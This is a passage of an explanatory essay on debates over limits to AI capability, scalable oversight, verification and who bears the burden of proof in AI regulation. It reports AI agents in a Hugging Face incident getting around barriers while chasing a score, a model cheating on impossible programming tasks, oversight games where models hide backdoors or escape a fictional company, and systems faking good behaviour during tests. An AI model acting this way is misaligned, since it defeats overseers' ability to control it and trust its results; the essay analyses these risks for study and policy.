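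Even the most successful extrapolation in this field did not go very far. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Generating sixty times as many answers increases the distance *d* by only about 30%. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down once models can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do.

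## Could the absence of limits count against the danger?

The attack on Hugging Face needed capable agents. Even so, some critics think unlimited capability would make advanced AI safer, or at least no more dangerous. They accept step 1 of the case for danger but argue for a lower probability at a later step.

### No thought beyond us

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks warnings about superintelligence are mistaken when they compare people to insects, as they often do. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is computation. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other, and he counts the brain as such a computer. He concludes that people can think anything an AI can, given enough time and memory.

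The astronomer Martin Rees believes that aliens might understand physics that we can't, much as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch replied that even if some concepts needed a special kind of brain, the special part would itself be a kind of computer, so engineers could build a substitute and add it to a human brain.

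"Enough time" can be very long. Carlsmith's best guess is that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person doing those operations with pencil and paper, one per second, would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of thought.

Deutsch answered that technology can remove differences in speed and memory, because whoever builds a faster computer can use it to speed up human thought as well. Patel doubted that human memory and speed are so easy to expand, and he seems right for the period that matters. An AI program can move to a faster chip as soon as the chip exists, but nobody knows how to move a brain onto one. People can use the chip through a screen and a keyboard, but they still read and decide at human speed.

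Memory raises a similar problem. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argued that a quantitative limit can amount to a qualitative one, since a finite brain can hold only theories up to a certain size. A comment there added that if there were something people couldn't think of, they would never notice. Our failure to find such a thing is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

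Patel also pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults can't do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, because they lack knowledge and culture rather than hardware. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. If he is right, humanity might also be able to understand a superintelligence's plan but never make the effort to do so.

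Universality is a claim about what minds can think, not about what they will do. Deutsch accepts that general AI could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". His optimism comes instead from his view that such systems would be people, and that people who grow up with full rights in an open society rarely become its enemies. He adds that a mind with a single obsession is bad at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, which would make a machine obsessed with paperclips a poor opponent.

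Deutsch's evidence for this is human prehistory, when he thinks oppressive cultures suppressed nearly all innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. The agents in the Hugging Face incident are a more direct test, and they got around barriers that OpenAI had put between them while pursuing only a score. Deutsch might reply that they were not general intelligences. The Decoder quotes him as saying that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, but a system can break into a computer without ever having chosen one.

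If Deutsch is right, humans could eventually check any plan. That helps an overseer who has time to check and an honest explanation to start from, but it helps much less in a conflict, where an AI's speed, memory and number of copies could decide the outcome.

### A machine that knows what we meant

In a common story about AI risk, someone tells a machine to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, and it floods a town to do so. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, calls such scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would not make elementary mistakes about what its users wanted, because working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. Pinker doesn't believe in unlimited intelligence, but on his argument, the more intelligent we imagine a machine to be, the less plausible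 the misunderstanding becomes.

The standard reply is that knowing a goal is different from adopting it. A con man may understand exactly what his victim wants without caring whether the victim gets it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls the general claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. Such a man could still plan brilliantly despite his bizarre preference.

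Pinker comes close to accepting the thesis. He argues in the same essay that an intelligent machine doesn't have to want to dominate anyone, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine can also be smart enough to know what we want without wanting to do it.

The orthogonality thesis proves less than people sometimes claim. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not which are easy to build. It therefore refutes the claim that a superintelligence *must* share our goals, but gives no estimate of how often one would.

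That depends on how people build these systems. Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. Developers have since made their most general systems by training them on human writing. The essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that this should change some minds, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation associated with Yudkowsky and Soares. It separates two problems:

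- **Specification:** writing down a goal that captures what people want.
- **Adoption:** getting a system to pursue that goal.

According to the essay, MIRI's researchers expected that it would be hard to get an AI to understand what people value and hard to get it to care, and GPT-4 has made the first look easier. GPT-4 usually does what users intend rather than what they literally say, and it can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. The essay doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the good ones.

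MIRI's researchers had worried that developers would have to fix a system's goal before the system was clever enough to understand it. The essay quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who admits that neither of them predicted that AI would become so good at language before it could match people at science. Developers can therefore use a model's understanding of human wishes while they are still shaping its goals. That understanding may also help with the problem Marklund and colleagues raise about how designers could supply enough information about what people want.

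Still, a judge as good as an ordinary person is only a proxy. It might rate everyday options well but fail, as reward models do, on the strange ones that a strong optimiser finds.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that orthogonality doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together from the same text. On this view, a model asked to run a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material. That fairly describes how current models usually answer, but it doesn't show that knowledge and values can't separate, since later training can change what a model does without removing what it knows. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, sometimes cheated on Anthropic's impossible programming tasks despite presumably understanding an instruction not to. It cheated much less often than the previous version, so training can also bring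 knowledge and behaviour closer together.

Pinker also argues that engineers would never hand control to a machine they hadn't tested. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their highs in the early twentieth century. Engineers achieved this partly by studying the accidents, which works only if people survive to study them. The Hugging Face attack also happened during a test, so testing can itself be dangerous.

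### Defence without limits

An essay in the online magazine Persuasion takes the warning that no law of physics prevents AI from becoming able to destroy humanity and replaces "destroy" with "save". The new sentence is just as true. If AI capability has no limit, then presumably alignment research, computer security and the quality of developers' proxies have none either. Larger reward models, for example, were harder to exploit.

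The swap shows that the absence of limits is not by itself evidence of danger or safety, because both sentences are only about what is possible. What happens depends on which ability arrives first and how large the gap between the two becomes.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the effect of such a gap. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. For each game, they worked out how skill on each side rises with a model's general ability. They measured general ability by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher, a gap at which voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

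| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | persuade a judge that its side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | hide among villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | conceal harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

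These figures already assume the best number of steps in a chain of overseers, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The chain works only if every step does, and four steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only about 66% of the time. Even so, in some of the theoretical cases that Engels and colleagues calculated, a chain raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. In games that favour the attacker, extra steps didn't help.

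The results are more encouraging when both sides improve together. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped overseers but not attackers. In Mafia, the ability to detect a liar rose faster than the ability to lie. Attackers gained more only in Backdoor Code, mainly by writing more backdoors that worked rather than by hiding them better. So a general rise in capability may favour oversight, even though a wider gap between the two sides harms it.

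These results come from simple games in which the models were following instructions to deceive, and acting out an escape in a game is very different from actually escaping. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to real systems. The direction of the effect is more believable, because it would be surprising if stronger opponents were no harder for overseers to control.

Engels and colleagues also point out that developers must succeed repeatedly. If each new system has probability *p* of escaping control for good, the chance of still being in control after *n* systems is:

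(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance *p* of losing control is 1% for each system, the chance of keeping control of them all falls to a half after 69 systems. If oversight could never get *p* below 1%, control would eventually fail. But if oversight can improve without limit, *p* might halve with each new system, and the chance of never losing control would be about 98%. The absence of limits on defence could therefore matter a great deal in the long run.

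However, most of the risk would still come from the early systems. If *p* starts at 50% and halves with each new system, the chance of never losing control is only about 29%, even though oversight becomes almost perfect within ten systems.

Companies also have to use the oversight methods that researchers invent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading company using these methods in production. Companies might use some without disclosing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that companies might decide oversight costs too much or takes too long.

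### A limit on checking

One proven limit seems to constrain only defenders. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved a general version of Turing's result about programs that may run forever. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has that property. Safe behavior is such a property, so a perfect safety checker for all AI systems is impossible.

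*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) sketches the reason. If someone built such a checker, an opponent could write a program that runs a copy of it on the program's own code. The program would misbehave if the verdict were "safe" and behave well if it were "unsafe", so the checker would be wrong either way.

The theorem concerns *every possible* program, but engineers don't have to check them all. No procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts a list correctly, but programmers have proved that particular sorting programs do. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI from parts that have proofs, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

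They also describe a simple filter, in which a second program checks each output before release and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. If both programs always finish, every released output meets the second program's standard. An agent that acts in a loop might never finish, but designers can add a counter that stops it after a fixed number of steps.

The guarantee depends on how good the judge is, because the filter releases anything harmful that the judge approves. This is the problem of imperfect proxies again, and it has little to do with Rice's theorem.

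Rice's theorem also doesn't explain why today's models are hard to verify. A language model takes a fixed amount of computation to produce each word, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input of a given length. But if an input has 1,000 places and each can hold any of 100,000 words or parts of words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to test. Developers therefore need proofs that cover many inputs at once, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule those out for a particular design.

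Safety is harder to verify in an AI that modifies itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can check a single fixed system. But he proves that no general procedure can tell whether a system that is safe now will stay safe after it next rewrites itself. He argues that using a stronger AI as supervisor would not solve this, because the supervisor would need checking too. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and he calls such a system narrow.

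That is an unusual use of "narrow", because it would include a system that surpassed people at everything and then stopped changing. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem also covers all possible ways for a system to rewrite itself, whereas designers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. He thinks such rules sacrifice generality. They probably do, but he doesn't show how much capability a developer would lose, which a company would want to know.

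The limit that Rice's theorem places on an AI's designers would also apply to an AI that wanted its successors to share its goals. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has reason to keep its final goals from changing, since it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Such an AI would have to stick to successors it could check, or risk creating one with different goals.

### A race with no ceiling

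The remaining question is how long AI systems stay dangerous before oversight catches up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* defines an "oversight gap" as the oversight AI research needs minus the oversight it gets, and argues that automating the research could widen or narrow this gap. The same idea applies to AI systems in general.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems need 100 units of oversight today and get 25. The need doubles every year, and serious harm becomes possible when it reaches 200, a year from now. Oversight also has no ceiling, and it grows faster than the need. Since the need starts at four times the supply, oversight must double two more times than the need does to catch up. From the time serious harm becomes possible until oversight catches up, there is a 10% chance of disaster each year.

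| Oversight doubles every | It catches up after | Dangerous interval | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | none | 0% |
| 6 months | 2 years | 1 year | 10% |
| 8 months | 4 years | 3 years | 27% |
| 11 months | 22 years | 21 years | 89% |

Neither quantity has a limit in any row, and oversight always ends up ahead. The chance of disaster still ranges from zero to almost 90% because it depends on how long the dangerous interval lasts.

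The gap would also be a poor guide to progress. In the third row, it grows from 75 units to about 237 over nearly three years, then disappears in the next 14 months. Someone who measured it in the second year would see oversight falling further behind, even though it was on course to catch up.

Slowing capability growth can shorten the dangerous interval. If the need for oversight doubles every 18 months instead of every 12, and oversight still doubles every 8, the interval shrinks from three years to less than one. The chance of disaster falls from 27% to 9%. But oversight research may itself depend on capable AI. If the slowdown slows oversight by the same proportion, so that it doubles only every 12 months, the interval grows to four and a half years and the chance of disaster rises to 38%. In this example, the slowdown reduces the danger only if oversight still doubles at least every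 11 months or so.

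## Who has the burden of proof?

Nobody has measured how fast oversight of AI improves compared with the need for it, and nobody has proved whether a limit on capability lies near human level. Without that evidence, people on each side tend to say that the other side has to prove its case. But the burden of proof for what to believe is separate from the burden of proof for what to do while nobody knows.

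Courts distinguish between what is plausibly true and what they should take as true. Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, argues that missing evidence in a trial can support a conclusion about either. A judge may think that a defendant is probably guilty and still have to acquit, because the law treats convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. Similarly, someone could doubt that superintelligence is coming and still want rules in case it comes.

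### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is implausible before we look at the specific evidence for it, and he thinks the claim that machine intelligence will grow explosively is extraordinary in this sense. Its advocates therefore need to show more than that such growth is physically possible, that our evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations point towards it. He says we should consider it unlikely until they have much stronger evidence.

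The amount of evidence needed depends on the starting probability. Suppose we observe something that is ten times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 1% should move to about 9%, and someone who started at 20% should move to about 71%. Two people can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether an explosion is likely.

Some defenders of the hypothesis reply that accelerating growth is not unusual. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to estimates of the world's economic output since 10,000 BCE. Annual output rose from $1.6 billion at the start to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. On average, the economy doubled faster as it grew. Early doublings must have taken millennia, and the latest took 19 years.

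If the curve continued, output would become infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman takes this to mean that the model stops being accurate at some point. But he thinks that if the long-term pattern continues, another economic explosion will follow, most plausibly through AI.

Curves like this have failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The date was a joke, but the curve fitted the data they had. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Thorstad cites this forecast to warn that rapid growth often slows. Roodman's own model also predicts faster economic growth since 1990 than the world has had.

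Whether acceleration looks normal depends on how far back we look. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the last 10,000. He thinks falling birth rates help explain the difference. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer societies began to have fewer children, and that loop weakened. AI that could replace human workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, might restore the loop.

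This makes it harder to call acceleration extraordinary in itself, at least for someone who already expects AI of that kind. It gives much less support to the forecasts that Thorstad objects to most. He describes a model of Bostrom's in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 18 months. Nothing in Roodman's data grew nearly that fast, and the data measure economic output rather than intelligence.

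Advocates can also reduce their burden of proof by claiming less. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complained that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI reaches human level without accelerating growth. He doesn't object to this weaker claim but thinks it is a different one that needs its own discussion. Step 2 of the case for danger falls somewhere between the weak and strong hypotheses. It doesn't depend on an explosion and needs less evidence than the claim that one will occur.

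### The dispute over "absent defeaters"

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present his argument in New York and accused him of shifting the burden of proof. The IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, republished his review. Pigliucci wrote that anyone who makes a novel claim has to give positive reasons for it. He also thought that the qualification "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

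The published version of the argument is better than that. Chalmers counts only unfavourable circumstances and a lack of motivation as defeaters, not a lack of ability. He explicitly declines to include everything that would prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. He also gives positive reasons for his premises.

However, Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurry and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it. Suppose progress stops because the next generation of AI needs more electricity than anyone can supply. A critic would say that the machines never had the ability to improve themselves further, while a defender could say that they had it and lacked only the electricity. Chalmers thinks this matters little for his purposes, but it matters a lot for a forecast, because shortages of electricity, data and money are among the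 limits AI is likely to reach first.

Another philosopher, Prinz (2013), points out that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters. If there is a 90% chance of superintelligence without defeaters but only a 50% chance that none will occur, the forecast is 45%. Chalmers's argument can succeed on its own terms without the second number, but anyone who uses it to predict the future has to estimate that number too.

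### When finding nothing is evidence

An argument from ignorance treats the lack of proof for a claim as proof that the claim is false. Two examples are "nobody has proved that AI has a limit, so it has none" and "nobody has proved that AI can far surpass people, so it can't". Textbooks usually call this a fallacy, but *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

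Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains the difference with an example. If a bear had visited a snowy cabin, it would probably have left tracks, so someone who looks for tracks and finds none has evidence that no bear came. She has no such evidence if she never looked. She also has none if a friend covers up any tracks, because she would then find nothing whether or not a bear had come.

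The same reasoning applies to a hard limit near human level. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that one exists, and think that researchers would have found it by now with a probability of 20%. Suppose also that nobody would mistakenly "find" a limit that wasn't there. Since they have found none, the probability becomes:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

If researchers would have found the limit with a probability of 90%, it falls to 9%.

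| Starting probability of a limit | After a search with a 20% chance of finding it | After a search with a 90% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 47% |

Calculations based on Landauer's limit directly suggest that machines have room to become much more efficient than brains, so for physical limits on computation, we don't have to rely on a failure to find one. A mathematical limit on learning or reasoning would be easier to miss. Researchers have tried to prove one, but they struggle to define human-level ability in a way that is both realistic and precise enough for a proof. If such a limit existed, the chance that they would have found it by now seems more reasonably put near 20% than near 90%, so the lack of a proof should change our minds only a little.

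Better evidence comes from tasks at which machines already outperform the best people, such as chess, though success at one task is no evidence about success at another.

Sceptics also complain that demanding proof of a negative makes the belief in superintelligence untestable, just as nobody can prove that flying saucers don't exist. If computer chips stopped getting faster, a believer could reply that a new design might restart progress unless the laws of physics forbid it, and so could never lose the argument. A believer who reasons like this can't count faster progress as support, because if faster progress would make superintelligence more likely, its absence must make superintelligence less likely.

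Believers can answer the complaint by saying in advance what would count against them. This could be a finding that the brain's algorithms are close to the best possible, or that extra computing power no longer improves AI. A prediction with a date is better still. On Roodman's curve, world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, almost seven times its 2019 level, so anyone who relies on it will know fairly soon whether it has failed.

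Sceptics can make their own view untestable in the same way. Someone who believes AI capability has a limit near human level, and raises that limit slightly whenever a machine passes it, will never have to give up the belief either.

### Acting before anyone knows

The 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 include the Capability Caution Principle: because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Conn (2017) asked several researchers about this principle in *How Smart Can AI Get?*. They generally agreed with it, but for very different reasons.

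Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought AI safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become as capable as possible. He added that "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape". Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle because he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But it also bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI.

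Two researchers at IBM supported the principle because they were hopeful about AI. Guruduth Banavar did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become. Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit on how far it could enhance human intelligence.

Yampolskiy and Banavar both favor the principle that people should not assume a limit on AI capability, but that principle isn't enough for a government to decide what to do. Conn goes further and interprets it to mean that, without concrete evidence, it is safer to assume there are no upper limits at all. Taken literally, that is also a strong assumption, and it contradicts known physics. It could still be a sensible rule for planning, but only if the plans don't cost too much, and Yampolskiy's remark doesn't address their cost.

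The cost is easy to include. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000. If *p* is the probability of the loss without the precaution, it is worthwhile when:

*p* × 1,000 > 1

So *p* only has to exceed 0.1% if the precaution works. If it would prevent only one disaster in ten, the threshold rises to 1%. The threshold rises much further if the precaution also delays something valuable, such as new medicines.

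| Total cost of the precaution | Threshold if it always works | Threshold if it prevents one disaster in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 51, including 50 in lost benefits | 5.1% | 51% |
| 201, including 200 in lost benefits | 20.1% | never worthwhile |

Here one burden can be met without the other. Someone who accepts Thorstad's argument and puts the chance of a disaster at only 1% should still pay for the cheap precaution in the first row if it works reliably. In his reply to critics, Chalmers writes that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. This modest claim is hard to dispute, because a hundred salaries are a small expense for the world. In the second row, the same 1% would not be enough to justify a long halt to AI research.

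**Lost benefits** can include lives. In the interview, Thorstad says that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations, has moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more away from causes such as saving lives at $5,000 each. The interviewer, Jacob Haimes, estimates that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024. At $5,000 a life, that money could have saved 36,000 people. Not all of it would otherwise have gone to global health, but even a precaution that restricts nobody uses money that could have done good elsewhere.

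The usual answer is that extinction would kill about eight billion people. On that basis, spending $180 million on AI safety saves as many lives on average as spending the same amount on global health if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 220,000. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller.

This answer raises a different objection, about tiny probabilities of vast losses. Nobody can measure whether a research grant has lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 220,000. It might have raised the chance by as much, for example by producing an idea that AI companies used to make their systems more capable. If the possible loss is large enough, an unmeasurable effect in either direction outweighs everything we can measure, and we can no longer use the calculation to determine which choice is better.

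This is a good reason to distrust arguments that depend on very small probabilities. It does not apply to people who think the probability is large, and many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. These people need to show that their estimate deserves any trust and that a proposed precaution would work.

Thorstad argues that if the danger is distant, later generations will be richer and better informed, and today's safety methods may not suit the AI of their time. These are reasons to wait, as long as people get enough warning to act later.

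### Where institutions put the burden

In October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* announced the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the statement's supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates.

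The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, which seems to be a popular position. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025), cited a survey in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI at least until someone proves it safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

But this burden could be impossible to meet. If scientists can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building one, a ban that lasts until they agree it is safe will never end. Supporters of such a ban would have to explain what evidence from weaker systems could produce a consensus, or accept that the ban might be permanent.

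The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes rules that don't depend on such a consensus. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls for hard caps on the computing power developers can use to train and run AI, enforced by law and by security features built into the chips. Only a few companies make these chips, which he thinks makes enforcement feasible. Inspectors would measure computing power, which is much easier than judging whether a system is dangerous.

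However, a fixed cap would become less restrictive over time. If software efficiency tripled every year, then five years from now a training run at the cap would accomplish as much as a run 243 times as large would today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or find a way to slow improvements in software.

Aguirre also wants strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under strict liability, someone who sues has to show only that the product caused the harm, not that the developer was careless, as they normally would. For the most dangerous systems, he would require guarantees of safety and control before development begins.

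A developer could try to meet such a requirement with a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and rail industries already use safety cases. Bengio and colleagues ask for something similar when they call for developers to show that their plans keep risks acceptable.

Showing that an AI system is safe can take a lot of evidence. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a system causes a serious failure in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the developer needs about 3,000 of them without a single failure. Even then, a clean record proves very little if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, because testers would see no failures whether or not the system was dangerous. A safety case for a very capable system therefore needs some evidence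 that the system can't fake, such as results from a reliable inspection of its internal workings.

AI companies have sometimes accepted a burden of this kind voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. Under this promise, OpenAI itself decides how much evidence is enough and whether it has provided it.

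A company can also withdraw such a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reason for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival overtakes it. But if every company reasons this way and the race is close, no company will pause, even when the evidence of safety is weak.

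Laws can bind all competitors in a market at once, but those in force don't require developers to make a safety case before training. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to get a regulator's approval before they train a model. The EU has also postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

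Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want drastic restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that measures designed to stop superintelligence would do a lot of harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, partly because they would concentrate power in a few companies. They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing society to limit the damage from AI and recover from it. Better computer security, for example, helps against attacks by both people and machines, so it is worth having no matter who is right about superintelligence.

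Resilience is a good policy for harms that people can survive and learn from, but it offers much less against a disaster from which nobody can recover. A government that relies on resilience alone is betting that the first serious failure will be recoverable. Narayanan and Kapoor think that bet is reasonable because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt. Supporters of a ban expect AI to become uncontrollable before anyone has learned from smaller failures, so they consider the bet reckless.
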